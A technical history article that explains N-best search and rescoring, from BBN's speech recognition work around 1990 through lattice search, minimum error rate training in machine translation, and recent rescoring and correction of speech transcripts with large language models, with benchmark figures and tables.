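# N-best lists and rescoring, from BBN speech recognition to best-of-N sampling

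## Why keep more than one guess, and how is the list made?

An N-best list holds the N most probable outputs that a program finds in a fast first search, ranked and with their scores. Each entry, called a hypothesis, is one complete possible output, such as a transcribed sentence. The program then scores each hypothesis again with slower and better models, a step called rescoring, reorders the list and returns the top entry. Researchers at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described the method for speech recognition in 1989 and 1990, with funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Machine translation researchers later adopted it. Developers of large language models now use the same two steps when they draw many answers from a model and return the one that a scoring program rates highest.

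The speech recognisers of the time combined two statistical models. *Word dependent N-best search method*, a BBN patent by Schwartz and Austin, describes the usual arrangement. The recogniser cuts the signal into frames of about 10 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a code for its spectrum, the mix of frequencies in it. An acoustic model gives the probability of those codes for any proposed sentence. It represents each phoneme, or speech sound, as a hidden Markov model, a short chain of states with one set of probabilities for moving between states and another for the spectra that each state produces. The states are called hidden because the recogniser observes only the spectra. A language model, which the BBN papers also call a grammar, gives the probability of the word sequence. In a first-order language model, each word's probability depends only on the word before it. If X is the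 sound and W a sentence, the recogniser has to find the W that maximises P(X | W) × P(W).

The recogniser can't score every possible sentence one by one because there are far too many, so it runs a beam search. It moves through the recording frame by frame, extends every partial sentence (a "theory", in BBN's vocabulary) and drops those whose scores fall far below the best. In the common Viterbi form of the search, when two paths reach the same state in the same frame, the search keeps only the better one. Dropping the other doesn't change the final answer as long as nothing later in the sentence depends on where the two paths differed. A first-order language model meets this condition once both paths are inside the same word.

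Grammar and meaning break that condition. BBN was building a spoken language system, which would act on a request as well as transcribe it. *The N-Best Algorithm*, a 1989 workshop paper by Chow and Schwartz, listed knowledge sources, or models that help to choose the sentence, that such a system might use: syntax, semantics, discourse, pragmatics and prosody. Many of these sources link words that are far apart, such as a verb and its subject. A search that includes them cannot merge some partial sentences that a simpler model would let it merge, so it has to track many more of them. The search also runs from left to right, so every source would have to predict the next word, which is awkward for a theory of meaning. *Search Algorithms for Software-Only Real-Time Recognition with Very Large Vocabularies*, a 1993 BBN paper by Nguyen, Schwartz and colleagues, recalled that the group had at first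 assumed that all the sources had to be inside one search, and that DARPA had funded major programmes in special chips and parallel computers to make real-time recognition possible.

Chow and Schwartz instead applied the sources in order. Those that narrow the choice most for the least computation go first and produce a list of whole sentences, and the others score only the sentences on that list. In *Efficient, High-Performance Algorithms for N-Best Search*, Schwartz and Austin (1990) estimated that a first-order language model cuts perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words to choose from at each step) at least tenfold for little computation, while a full model of syntax and semantics, applied to every partial sentence, usually takes more computation and narrows the choice less. A parser can process each sentence on the list in a fraction of a second. Because the list is a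 small amount of text, the recogniser and parser could come from different laboratories and run on different machines.

But rescoring cannot recover a sentence that the first search left out. The method's usefulness depends on how often the right sentence is on the list and how much computation it takes to make the list.

### The exact algorithm

An ordinary Viterbi search cannot simply print its runners-up, because it has thrown most of them away. Chow and Schwartz changed what the search stores. At each state, in each frame, their algorithm does the following:

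1. It collects the theories that arrive from the preceding states, each with its own word history, meaning the complete sequence of words so far.
2. It adds the probabilities of theories whose histories are identical, since these are the same words with slightly different timing.
3. It keeps a separate record for every different history.
4. It discards any record whose probability falls too far below that of the best record at that state, and keeps at most N of the rest.

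For a state s inside a word, a history h and a frame t, the record amounts to

score(s, h, t) = P(x_t | s) × Σ_r P(s | r) × score(r, h, t − 1)

where x_t is the spectrum in frame t and r runs over the states that can come before s. The same h stands on both sides, so two different sentences never mix. A Viterbi search takes the maximum over r where this one takes the sum, and it has no h at all. When a theory reaches the end of a word, that word joins its history and the language model's probability multiplies its score. The records left in the final state, sorted, are the N-best list.

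Taking the sum is useful in itself, because a Viterbi search finds the most likely sequence of states, which may not give the most likely sequence of words. Recognition errors are usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In *Toward a Real-Time Spoken Language System Using Commercial Hardware*, a BBN paper of June 1990, Austin, Peterson and colleagues found that adding probabilities within words lowered the word error rate from 8% to 6% in one comparison.

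The algorithm is exact in the sense that it finds the N best sentences within a set distance of the best, provided that the overall beam is wide enough. Schwartz and Austin bounded the error in the scores by the length of the sentence times the pruning threshold, so for 1,000 frames and a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, every score is right to within 10⁻¹² of the highest. The memory for each state grows N-fold, but computation grows more slowly. When the program merges several sets of N theories at a state, it finds the best incoming score immediately, uses it to discard most of the other theories, and trims the remainder by counting instead of sorting. This avoids the order-N² work that merging seems to require. Chow and Schwartz measured the total computation and found that it rose with about the square root of N.

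Austin and colleagues reported that the exact search took about 3,000 times real time to find 20 answers and about 10,000 times real time to find 100. Finding five times as many answers therefore took a little over three times as long, so the time grew faster than the square root of the number of answers but less than proportionally. At 10,000 times real time, a three-second request would take more than eight hours to process.

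### Where the right sentence lands

Chow and Schwartz printed one list in full, for the request "Set chart switch resolution to high". The right answer came fifth.

| Rank | Hypothesis | Word errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set charts which resolution to five | 3 |
| 2 | Set charts which resolution to high | 2 |
| 3 | Set charts which resolution to on | 3 |
| 4 | Set chart switch resolution to five | 1 |
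| 5 | Set chart switch resolution to high | 0 |
| 6 | Set chart switch resolution to on | 1 |
| 7 | Set charts which resolution to the high | 3 |
| 8 | Set the charts which resolution to five | 4 |

The top entry gets three of six words wrong, a word error rate of 50%, although it sounds almost the same as the request because "chart switch" and "charts which" are pronounced nearly alike. A parser has good grounds to reject every entry containing "charts which", which leaves ranks 4, 5 and 6. Choosing among those requires information about which settings the resolution can take. That is a matter of meaning, which a model that looks back only one word does not capture.

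Chow and Schwartz recorded the rank of the correct sentence in the N-best list for each of 215 test sentences. They used a first-order class grammar, which sorts the vocabulary into classes and gives the probability of one class following another. With this grammar, which had a perplexity of 100, the correct sentence had an average rank of 1.8, and 99% of the correct sentences were among the top 24. *The N-best algorithms* (Schwartz and Chow, 1990), the conference version of the work, reported the same figures. Without any grammar, the perplexity rose to 1,000, and about 20% of the correct sentences were missing from lists of 100. The first search therefore needed at least a simple language model to produce a list worth rescoring. The test used an old acoustic model with twice the word error rate of BBN's latest, so Chow and Schwartz expected the ranks to improve.

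The correct sentence's rank also depends on the sentence's length. If each word has an independent 8% chance of being wrong, a 10-word sentence comes out entirely right 43% of the time, and a 20-word sentence only 19% of the time. The correct sentence moves down the list as errors accumulate. Schwartz and Austin pointed out that N then has to rise significantly for the list to contain it equally often.

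Just two points of uncertainty fill the first six places in the printed list, which cover every combination of two readings of "chart switch" and three of the last word. Ortmanns, Ney and Aubert (1997), in *A word graph algorithm for large vocabulary continuous speech recognition*, illustrated the general problem with a deliberately simple case. If a speaker says ten words and each has two possible readings, a list needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sentences to hold every combination. Twenty such words would need more than a million.

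A word lattice avoids the repetition by storing the hypotheses in a graph. Each edge is a word and each path from start to end is a hypothesis, so the ten-word example takes only 20 edges. Ortmanns and colleagues preferred "word graph" where the words must join without gaps or overlaps in time, but many writers use the two names interchangeably. Later systems rescored lattices directly. In 1990 the same idea provided a way to make the list with less computation.

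### Cheaper lists

Schwartz and Austin noticed that most entries on a list differ by a single word, and that the exact search repeats much of its work for each of them. If two theories differ only in a word several places back, the gap between their scores should stay constant from there on. They tested two approximations that exploit this. The approximate scores don't have to be perfect as long as the right sentence is on the list, because the program can rescore each sentence separately at the end.

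The lattice N-best algorithm keeps a single theory at each state inside a word, as a one-best search does. At the end of each word, in every frame, it stores all the theories that arrive there, with their scores, and passes on only the best score and a pointer to the stored set. When the recording ends, the program works backwards through the stored sets to assemble complete sentences. The search takes no more computation than finding one answer, and the program can then extract the 100 best sentences without a noticeable delay. The algorithm also yields more answers for longer sentences, where more are needed.

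Its weakness is that it can get the timing of words wrong. It keeps one theory per state, so a word has only one starting time, which is set by the best preceding word. Suppose one candidate for the preceding word ends a few frames earlier than another. The following word should start at a different time after each, but the search keeps only the time that suits the better-scoring candidate. The other candidate gets far too low a score or disappears.

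The word-dependent algorithm fixes this with a moderate amount of computation. Schwartz and Austin reasoned that the best starting time for a word depends on the word before it and probably on nothing earlier. So within a word, the search keeps separate scores for different previous words and ignores the rest of the history. When the word ends, the search records the score for each previous word and carries forward a single theory, labeled with the word that just ended. Each state needs 3 to 6 records, compared with 20 to 100 in the exact algorithm. Ortmanns and colleagues later built their word graphs on the same assumption, called the word-pair approximation.

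Schwartz and Austin compared all three algorithms on 300 sentences with the class grammar. Each put the correct sentence first about 62% of the time. At rank 100, the lattice algorithm was still missing 8% of the correct sentences and the word-dependent algorithm 4%. The word-dependent algorithm found about as many correct sentences as the exact one at every rank, and slightly more by the end of the list. The exact search had pruned some correct sentences after a stretch that scored poorly, while the word-dependent search kept them because each of its theories takes over the best score from two words back.

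These figures are worse than the 99% within 24 from the year before, but the test sentences were different, and the acoustic models were plain ones that ignored how neighbouring words change a word's sound. Austin and colleagues' results on the same 300 sentences show that the list was still useful. With the class grammar, the word error rate was 8.2%, and the top sentence contained at least one error 38.7% of the time. The correct sentence was missing from the top 20 in 7.0% of cases and from the top 100 in 4.0%. A perfect method of choosing from the top 100 could therefore have cut the sentence error rate to about a tenth of what it was.

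### Searching backwards

The word-dependent algorithm was about five times faster than the exact one, but still far from real time. Much of the remaining waste came from the beam search, which typically had to follow more than 1,000 theories in case one improved later in the sentence, though nearly all of them would fail. Schwartz and Austin reduced this waste by finding out what came later before starting the slow search.

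In the forward-backward search, a quick pass with simplified models first goes through the whole recording. For each frame it saves the words that could plausibly end there, typically about 20, with their scores. The detailed search then runs from the end of the recording to the beginning. Before it extends a theory backwards into a word w at frame t, it checks whether w is among the words saved for that frame. If so, it computes

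α_t(w) × β_t(w) / α_T

where α_t(w) is the forward score of everything up to the end of w, β_t(w) is the backward score of everything after it, and α_T is the score of the whole recording. The result estimates how much of the total probability passes through that word at that moment. If it is too small, the search abandons the extension. An ordinary beam search judges a theory on the part of the sentence it has covered; here each theory has an estimate for the entire sentence.

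The number of active phoneme models in the backward pass fell from about 800 to 20, and Schwartz and Austin saw no additional search errors. The reduction applies only to the backward pass, so the method is worthwhile only when the forward pass needs much less computation, for instance because it uses a simpler grammar. Nguyen and colleagues dated the idea to 1986, when BBN wanted to search large language models. By 1993, their backward pass ran about 1,000 times faster than it otherwise would have, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words.

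The arrangement suited a live system. The forward pass could run while the person was still talking, and its best sentence went to the parser at once. Parsing took about half a second per sentence, which was long enough for the backward pass to produce most or all of the other candidates.

Austin and colleagues reported the speedups made between January and June 1990. A more compact form of the statistical grammar gave a factor of 5, the word-dependent algorithm another 5, and the forward-backward search 40, for a combined factor of 1,000. Tidier code and a faster processor together gave a further factor of 20. These gains cut the search time from 10,000 times real time to half of real time. The forward pass was harder to speed up. With the class grammar, it ran in real time only with a narrower beam, which left 9.3% of the correct sentences out of the top 100, compared with 4.0% for a wider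 beam.

Other groups were working on the same problem. At a conference in Paris in September 1989, a month before the Cape Cod workshop, Steinbiss presented *Sentence-hypotheses generation in a continuous-speech recognition system*, and Marino and Monte presented *Generation of multiple hypothesis in connected phonetic-unit recognition*. Both papers described methods for getting several hypotheses out of one search. The textbook chapter *Large Vocabulary Search Algorithms* nevertheless credits BBN with the first published N-best algorithm, which seems inconsistent with these dates and with a 1984 paper by Steve Young on multiple solutions that Schwartz and Austin cite. They claimed only that the exact algorithm was unique in giving every hypothesis its correct summed probability.

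In 1991 Frank Soong and Eng-Fong Huang combined a forward pass with a backward search that always extends the partial sentence with the best total score, so it completes sentences in order from best to worst. Schwartz and Austin judged this method less accurate than their own, partly because it does not add together the scores of different paths that produce the same words.

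## What did rescoring gain in the DARPA speech programmes?

DARPA tested the speech groups it funded on shared sets of recordings, so their results could be compared directly. In the Resource Management test, speakers read aloud requests to a naval database, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. For ATIS (Air Travel Information System), volunteers asked for flight information in their own words, and a system had to find the answer in a database as well as transcribe the question. In the Wall Street Journal test, systems transcribed dictated newspaper text, with vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words.

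Because an N-best list is plain text, laboratories could also combine their recognisers. A second group could score each sentence with a different kind of model and return the scores, without writing its own search algorithm.

### Adding up the scores

Boston University had an acoustic model that was too slow to search with. Its stochastic segment model scored each phoneme as a whole instead of frame by frame. In February 1991, Ostendorf, Kannan and colleagues, in *Integration of Diverse Recognition Methodologies Through Reevaluation of N-Best Sentence Hypotheses*, reported a way round this. BBN's recogniser, BYBLOS, listed the top 20 sentences for each recording, and the Boston model rescored only those. Each sentence then received a total score:

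w₁ log P(HMM) + w₂ log P(grammar) + w₃ log P(segment) + w₄ × words + w₅ × phonemes

Rescoring gives each candidate sentence a weighted sum of its log scores from BBN's hidden Markov model, the language model and the Boston model, and its counts of words and phonemes. This is called a log-linear combination. The counts correct a recogniser's tendency to insert too many short words or too few. The weights matter because the models' scores are on different scales. For example, a hidden Markov model treats successive frames as independent when they are not, and so exaggerates the differences between sentences' scores.

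To set the weights, Ostendorf and colleagues took sentences with known transcripts and minimised a generalised mean of r(i), the rank of the correct answer for sentence i:

m = [ (1/S) Σ r(i)^p ]^(1/p)

where S is the number of sentences. With p = 1 this is the average rank, which suits a system that passes its list to a parser. As p approaches −∞, only first places count, which suits dictation. They mostly used p = −1 and found that the choice made little difference. Their search procedure, Powell's method, improves the weights along one direction at a time. It often got stuck at a local optimum, so they ran it from several starting points.

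On the February 1989 Resource Management test, BYBLOS's first choice was entirely correct for 71.3% of the sentences. Rescoring the N-best list with the same hidden Markov model raised this to 75.7%, because the search that made the list had used approximations. Adding the segment model raised it to 79.3%, although that model alone got 68.0% right. Two models can do better together than either alone if they make different mistakes.

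The February 1991 benchmark showed no such gain. The combined system got 73.0% of the sentences right, the same as the hidden Markov model alone, and the word error rate rose from 5.3% to 5.6%. The benchmark's use of a simpler segment model, which ignored neighbouring phonemes, does not explain the result. On the 1989 sentences, that model added 3.1 percentage points when the sum included scores from a statistical grammar, but 0.3 points with the benchmark's word-pair grammar, which only specifies which words may follow which. The benefit of a new model therefore depended heavily on what else was in the sum. Ostendorf and colleagues describe no separate tuning set for the 79.3% result, so that figure may be too high.

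Kannan, Ostendorf and Rohlicek, in *Weight Estimation for N-Best Rescoring* (1992), changed the tuning target from the rank of the correct sentence to the word error rate of the top-ranked sentence. A small change in the weights usually doesn't change the order of a list, so the error rate is constant over regions of possible weights and jumps at their edges. They tried a grid of weights and, where several regions tied for the lowest error rate, took the centre of the largest. The best weights still differed between test sets, but weights tuned on the February 1989 sentences reduced the word error rate on the October 1989 sentences from 3.8% to 3.3%.

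*Improving State-of-the-Art Continuous Speech Recognition Systems Using the N-Best Paradigm* (Austin, Zavaliagkos and colleagues, 1992) describes a neural network that gave BBN a larger improvement on the same October sentences. The segmental neural net took five frames sampled from a phoneme and estimated which of 53 phonemes it was. Nobody had an efficient way to search for phoneme boundaries with such a network, so the hidden Markov model supplied the boundaries for every sentence on the list.

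The lists also helped train the network. Where a wrong hypothesis differed from the true transcript, Austin and colleagues gave the network the mismatched sounds as examples to reject. If the speaker had said "carriers were in Atlantic" and the list contained "carriers one Atlantic", the network learned to reject "one" at that point. This training lowered the network's own word error rate from 11.6% to 9.0%.

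That was still far worse than the hidden Markov model's 3.5% on the same development sentences. Combining the two gave 3.3% with two hypotheses per list, 2.9% with four and 2.8% with 20, so the first few alternatives provided most of the gain. On the October 1989 test, which was not used for tuning, the error rate fell by about 20%, from 3.8% to 3.0%.

### List length in the ATIS system

HARC, BBN's system for ATIS, combined BYBLOS with a language-understanding program called DELPHI. *BBN BYBLOS and HARC February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Results*, by Kubala, Barry and colleagues, describes the version BBN entered in DARPA's February 1992 evaluation. BYBLOS worked in four passes. The first two, one forward and one backward, produced the N-best list using a bigram language model. The third rescored each sentence on the list with triphones, which are phoneme models that depend on the sounds on either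 side, including those across a word boundary. The fourth used a trigram model, which looks back two words.

BYBLOS had a word error rate of 6.2% on the 687 utterances that had a definite answer, and 9.4% on all 971. Both rates were significantly better than any other entrant's. HARC also had the lowest weighted understanding error of the seven systems, at 43.7. This measure counts a wrong answer twice as heavily as a failure to answer. Rescoring was only part of the reason for BBN's success. On an older test set, BYBLOS's word error rate had fallen from 14.4% to 7.8% since October 1991, and Kubala and colleagues credited better-matched training recordings and automatic pause detection as well as the trigram model.

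DELPHI went down the list in order and stopped at the first sentence it could turn into a database query, rather than adding its own score to a weighted sum. BBN had previously set no limit on how far down it could go, but had noticed that the answers tended to get worse further down. Before the evaluation, Kubala and colleagues therefore tested different list lengths on the October 1991 data, with and without fallback processing, in which DELPHI tries to interpret fragments of a sentence that it can't parse as a whole.

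| Hypotheses available to DELPHI | Weighted error, fallback off | Weighted error, fallback on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.2 | 64.6 |
| 5 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| 20 | 59.0 | 60.1 |

With text in place of the recogniser's output, the weighted error was 47.9. Using five hypotheses removed a little under half of the error that misrecognition had added, but using the next fifteen as well lost part of that gain. The reason is probably DELPHI's stopping rule. If DELPHI could not interpret any of the top five sentences, it might accept one further down that it could interpret but that the person had not said, and the scoring counted a wrong answer more heavily than no answer. BBN chose a list of five. It also had DELPHI try the whole list without fallback processing first and turn it on only if nothing worked, which lowered the weighted error slightly further, to 56.6.

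### When the best sentence is not on the list

Critics called the N-best method inadmissible because the weaker models used to generate the list could leave out the sentence that the full set of models would score highest.

In *Progressive-Search Algorithms for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (1993), Murveit, Butzberger and colleagues at the research institute SRI International argued that N-best lists were practical only for N in the tens or hundreds, while a word lattice could hold vastly more sentences. They also cited a private report from Schwartz at BBN that, on the 20,000-word task, correct sentences that would have scored highest under a trigram model were missing from lists of 100 about half the time.

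In SRI's progressive search, a fast recogniser builds a lattice, and a slower one then searches only the word sequences in that lattice. The process can repeat with better models each time. SRI removed the times and scores from the lattice and kept only which words could follow which, so that a later pass could correct a word boundary that the first had misplaced.

Murveit and colleagues measured the error rate of the most accurate path in each lattice, using 20 difficult Wall Street Journal sentences. The fast recogniser's own top choices had a word error rate of 27% to 30%. The most accurate path had an error rate of 10.57% in the smallest lattice, which had 278 word-to-word links, and 2.21% in one with 3,368 links. The sentences contained only about 400 words, so these rates represent 43 and 9 errors. With the narrowest beam in the first search, the rate stayed at 5.65% however many links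 the lattice kept, because that search had already dropped the missing words.

SRI's more advanced recogniser took 46 times real time with a 5,000-word bigram model, but only 5.6 times real time on the lattices, with no loss of accuracy. Searching with a trigram model took only about 50% longer than with a bigram model. Murveit and colleagues did not report whether the trigram lattices gave fewer errors than rescoring an N-best list, which was the main point in dispute.

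BBN made that comparison in 1994. Nguyen, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Is N-Best Dead?*, explained that BBN had found few lost sentences in ATIS or the 5,000-word dictation task. After DARPA's November 1992 evaluation they were less confident about 20,000 words. So they built a lattice search that used the stronger models before making any list:

1. A fast forward pass saved the likely word endings.
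2. A backward pass with a bigram model saved the starting times and scores of words.
3. A second forward pass saved their ending times and scores. The program combined the two sets of scores to decide which pairs of words could plausibly meet, and linked those pairs into a lattice. It then copied each word once for every word that could precede it, so that trigram scores and cross-word triphones could apply.
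4. A final backward pass searched this enlarged lattice.

The older method made its list with the weaker models and rescored it with the same stronger models that the lattice search used. To BBN's surprise, the lattice search was at first slightly less accurate, because it had so many more alternatives to choose from. If a lattice offers an average of ten choices after each word, a 20-word sentence has 10²⁰ possible versions. The correct sentence had sometimes outscored everything on the old list, but so had many wrong sentences, and the lattice search often found one of those. The short list had prevented some of these errors, because a sentence had to score well under both the weak and the strong models to win.

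Nguyen and colleagues then used N-best lists from the lattice search to retune the weights for the trigram model and for the word and phoneme counts, and searched the lattices again with the new weights. This gave 5% fewer word errors than the older method, a much smaller gain than they had hoped for. They concluded that the list had not been causing many search errors.

BBN kept using lists after the lattice search, mainly for models that needed too much computation to run on a lattice. The segmental neural net and Boston University's segment model each reduced word errors by about 10% when combined with the hidden Markov model. In ATIS, a model that looked back three words cut errors by 8%. It took almost no computation to apply to a list, but a lattice would have needed many copies of the same words. A new model only had to score one complete sentence at a time, so its designers could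 ignore the search.

Rescoring also let BBN tune the weights on several hundred listed sentences in seconds or minutes, where repeated recognition runs would have taken days. The company Paramax and New York University had no advanced recognisers of their own, but they could test their language programs on lists that BBN sent them.

### Neural language models

Neural networks made lattices harder to use. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network reads a sentence word by word and carries forward information from all the words so far, so its score for the next word can depend on the whole history. A lattice search therefore can't merge two paths without some approximation. This problem doesn't arise with an N-best list. Sundermeyer, Tüske and colleagues, in *Lattice Decoding and Rescoring with Long-Span Neural Network Language Models* (2014), adapted the lattice search by merging paths that shared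 their last nine words.

Sundermeyer and colleagues' baseline for French broadcast speech had a word error rate of 15.9% on the test data. Rescoring lists of 100 hypotheses with the LSTM reduced it to 14.8%. Lists of 1,000 reduced it to 14.6%, only 0.2 points lower and a relative cut of 8.2% from the baseline. Rescoring lattices gave 14.2%, a cut of 10.7%, and the best set-up reached 14.1%. Even the long lists had little variety, while a typical lattice held 10³⁵ paths.

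Large language models now fill the same role. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025), a survey, gives the usual formula as

(1 − λ) log P(W | X) + λ log P_LLM(W)

where the first probability comes from the recogniser and the weight λ needs tuning. This is the 1991 sum with fewer terms.

The weights still make a large difference. *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (Cinà, 2026) rescored lists of 100 candidate sentences decoded from electrodes in the brain of a person with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis. The decoder alone had a word error rate of 8.1%. The correct sentence was on the list 89% of the time, and always choosing the best sentence on each list would have reduced the error rate to 2.5%. With the decoder's published acoustic weight, the language model OPT-6.7b reduced the error rate from 8.1% to 7.8%. Retuning that weight reduced it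 further to 7.2%, a larger gain than adding the language model had produced. Jev, a commercial model trained to choose among fixed options, reached 6.9%, but its lead over OPT-6.7b could have been due to chance.

Cinà also asked OPT-6.7b and another open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to pick the best sentence from the whole list in one step. When they picked a sentence other than the decoder's first choice, it was correct at most 2.4% of the time. Their choices seemed to depend more on a sentence's position in the list than on the sentence itself.

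A better first recogniser leaves fewer errors for rescoring to correct. *Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition* (Li, Shinozaki and Kawahara, 2026) describes a method that saves computation by storing a language model's word-by-word probabilities in advance and looking them up during rescoring. On a difficult set of audiobook recordings, it reduced the word error rate of Whisper-small, an OpenAI recogniser, from 15.32% to 9.70%. The error rate of the much stronger Whisper-large-v3 rose from 4.34% to at least 4.45%. Whisper-base, the weakest of the three, also got slightly worse here, so a weak recogniser did not guarantee a gain. Overall, the method helped in 28 of 39 combinations of recogniser and test set.

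Longer lists can also stop helping even while better sentences are still being added. In *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, Novosad (2026) drew up to 128 candidates per recording from a recogniser with a 6.02% word error rate. Always choosing the best of 128 would have reduced this to 3.53%. A weighted sum of the recogniser's score and one from RoBERTa, a language model, levelled off near 5.89% from eight candidates onward. RoBERTa's score alone gave 9.75%, because a fluent sentence is not necessarily what the speaker said. Choosing the candidate with the lowest expected error, a method also used earlier in machine translation, worked better, reducing the error rate on separate test recordings from 5.96% to 5.42%.

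### Rewriting the list

A large language model can also read the list and write a new transcript, so it is not limited to choosing an existing entry, as rescoring has been since 1989. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (Hao, Amooie and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers. The recogniser had a word error rate of 13.5%, and a perfect choice from its five best hypotheses would have given 9.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 12.1% when choosing from the list, no better than a trigram model used during the original search. It reached 8.9% when it could write its own transcript.

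The public test sentences might have been in GPT-5.1's training data, so Hao and colleagues also recorded sentences from a storybook with no online edition and others written for the study. On these recordings the error rate fell from 21.1% to 13.8%, below the 18.0% that would have come from always choosing the best candidate in the list. Memorised test sentences therefore can't account for the improvement.

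A model that is free to rewrite can also damage a correct transcript. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition*, used a language model to correct lists of five candidate transcripts from Whisper, on test sets that included ATIS and the Wall Street Journal. They then gave the model a short text file of rules, which another program had generated from the model's earlier mistakes. Most of the rules were instructions to leave words unchanged.

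| Word error rate (%) | Top hypothesis | Best on list | Rewritten without rules | Rewritten with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 7.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Wall Street Journal | 4.9 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Clean audiobook speech | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Without the rules, 64% of the model's edits to the Wall Street Journal sentences made a correct word wrong. The rules reduced this to 35%. On the clean audiobook speech, where the top hypothesis was already nearly perfect, the best policy was still to change nothing.

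A model that corrects a transcript without the audio cannot check its changes against what was said. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, tested this with single transcripts instead of lists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed recordings and then corrected its own drafts. When it had only the text, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the drafts that had been perfect, depending on the test set. When it also had the recording, it did so in 1% to 3%. The text-only instructions were stricter, so the difference in instructions is unlikely to explain the extra errors. In one medical dictation, Gemini changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing" without the audio, but left the phrase unchanged when it had the audio.

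## What did reranking add to machine translation?

The speech groups mostly rescored their lists with separately trained models and then tuned a handful of weights. In discriminative reranking, a program learns from the lists themselves by comparing good candidates with bad ones and giving weight to the features that distinguish them. A feature can be any property of a complete candidate. Much of the early work was on parsing. In 2000 Michael Collins took the most probable trees that a parser produced for each sentence and trained a second model to put the best tree first. The second model used features of whole trees that would have been hard to include in the parser's own search. Eugene Charniak and Mark Johnson improved another parser in the same way in 2005.

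Parsing researchers could train on sentences with a known correct tree. A sentence has many good translations, though, and a human translator's exact wording is almost never on the list. Translation researchers needed an automatic way to decide which candidate was better, and most used BLEU:

BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the proportion of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in a human reference translation, c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. The first factor penalises short output, which could otherwise score well by including only the words most likely to match. The counts cover a whole test set, and researchers usually quote the result out of 100. Because BLEU measures shared wording, even a professional translation scores far below 100 against other professionals' translations.

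### Minimum error rate training

Translation programs of the early 2000s scored a candidate with the same kind of weighted sum as the speech systems. A developer could choose the weights that made the human translations most probable, but those weights would not necessarily give the best BLEU score. In 2003, Franz Josef Och published minimum error rate training, which searches for the weights whose top-ranked candidates have the fewest errors, or the highest BLEU score, on held-out sentences.

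Kannan and colleagues had dealt with the jumps in the error rate by trying a grid of weights. Och's method calculates exactly where the jumps are, for one weight at a time. While the other weights stay fixed, a candidate's total score is

a + b × w

where w is the weight that varies, b is the candidate's value for that feature, and a is the weighted sum of its other features. Plotted against w, each candidate is a straight line, so the winner can change only where two lines cross.

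Suppose a sentence has three candidates. A scores 0 and has 3 errors, B scores w − 1 and has 1 error, and C scores 2w − 4 and has 4 errors.

| w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 | A | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | C | 4 |

The lines for A and B cross at w = 1, and those for B and C cross at w = 3. A and C also cross, at w = 2, but this doesn't affect the choice because B is above both there. B scores highest everywhere between 1 and 3, so any weight in that range gives the minimum of one error.

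With hundreds of sentences, the program finds the crossings for each one, sorts them all along the w axis and adds up the sentences' errors in each interval. BLEU is not a sum of sentence scores, so the program instead adds up the counts of matching word sequences and the lengths, then calculates BLEU for each interval. It sets w inside the best interval and moves on to another weight. Each step is exact, but the process can still get stuck at a local optimum, so developers run it from several starting points, as Ostendorf and colleagues did with Powell's method.

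### Grammar as a feature

*A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Gildea and colleagues, 2004) used this training method to test whether grammar could improve translation from Chinese to English. The baseline system, trained on about 170 million English words, split a Chinese sentence into phrases, translated each phrase and rearranged the results. Its output often lacked a main verb or had words in the wrong order, errors that a parser might detect.

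The baseline produced 16,384 candidates for each sentence. Och and colleagues reranked the top 1,000, because some of the new features took a lot of computation. They tuned the weights on 993 sentences and tested them on 878 others, each with four human translations. A large team could try hundreds of syntactic features on the same lists. The published results include these:

| Added to the baseline | BLEU |
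|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6 |
| IBM Model 1 | 32.5 |
| Model linking fragments of the English tree to Chinese words | 32.0 |
| Probability that each phrase directly follows the one before | 32.0 |
| Order of the Chinese parts of speech | 31.8 |
| Model linking the whole English tree to Chinese words | 31.7 |
| Model linking the English tree to the Chinese tree | 31.6 |
| Combination of features | 32.9 |

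The best single feature was IBM Model 1, which dates from 1993, contains no grammar and ignores word order. For each Chinese word, it adds up the probabilities of that word given each English word in the candidate, then multiplies these sums across the sentence. If a candidate leaves out the translation of an important word, that word's sum is tiny and lowers the whole product. The baseline tended to drop such words, so even a crude model could correct it. Och and colleagues thought that Model 1 also helped to choose words that suited the rest of the sentence, because every English word contributes to the probability of every Chinese word.

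The 95% confidence intervals were about 0.8 points, and no syntactic feature produced a significant gain. Model 1's gain was barely significant, and the combination's gain of 1.3 points was also significant. Och and colleagues built the combination by repeatedly adding the feature that raised BLEU most, but did not specify whether they judged each addition on the tuning or test sentences. If they used the test sentences, the combination's BLEU score of 32.9 is probably a little too high.

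### Two oracle scores

An oracle score is the score a perfect selector would get from a list. Och and colleagues calculated it in two ways. For the "optimal" oracle, they chose the candidates with the highest BLEU against the reference translations and scored them against the same references. For the "round-robin" oracle, they chose candidates using one reference and scored them against the other three, then repeated this for each reference and averaged the results.

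| Candidates per sentence | Optimal oracle | Round-robin oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 16 | 33.2 | 29.9 |
| 256 | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| 1,024 | 40.0 | 31.7 |
| 4,096 | 41.8 | 32.0 |

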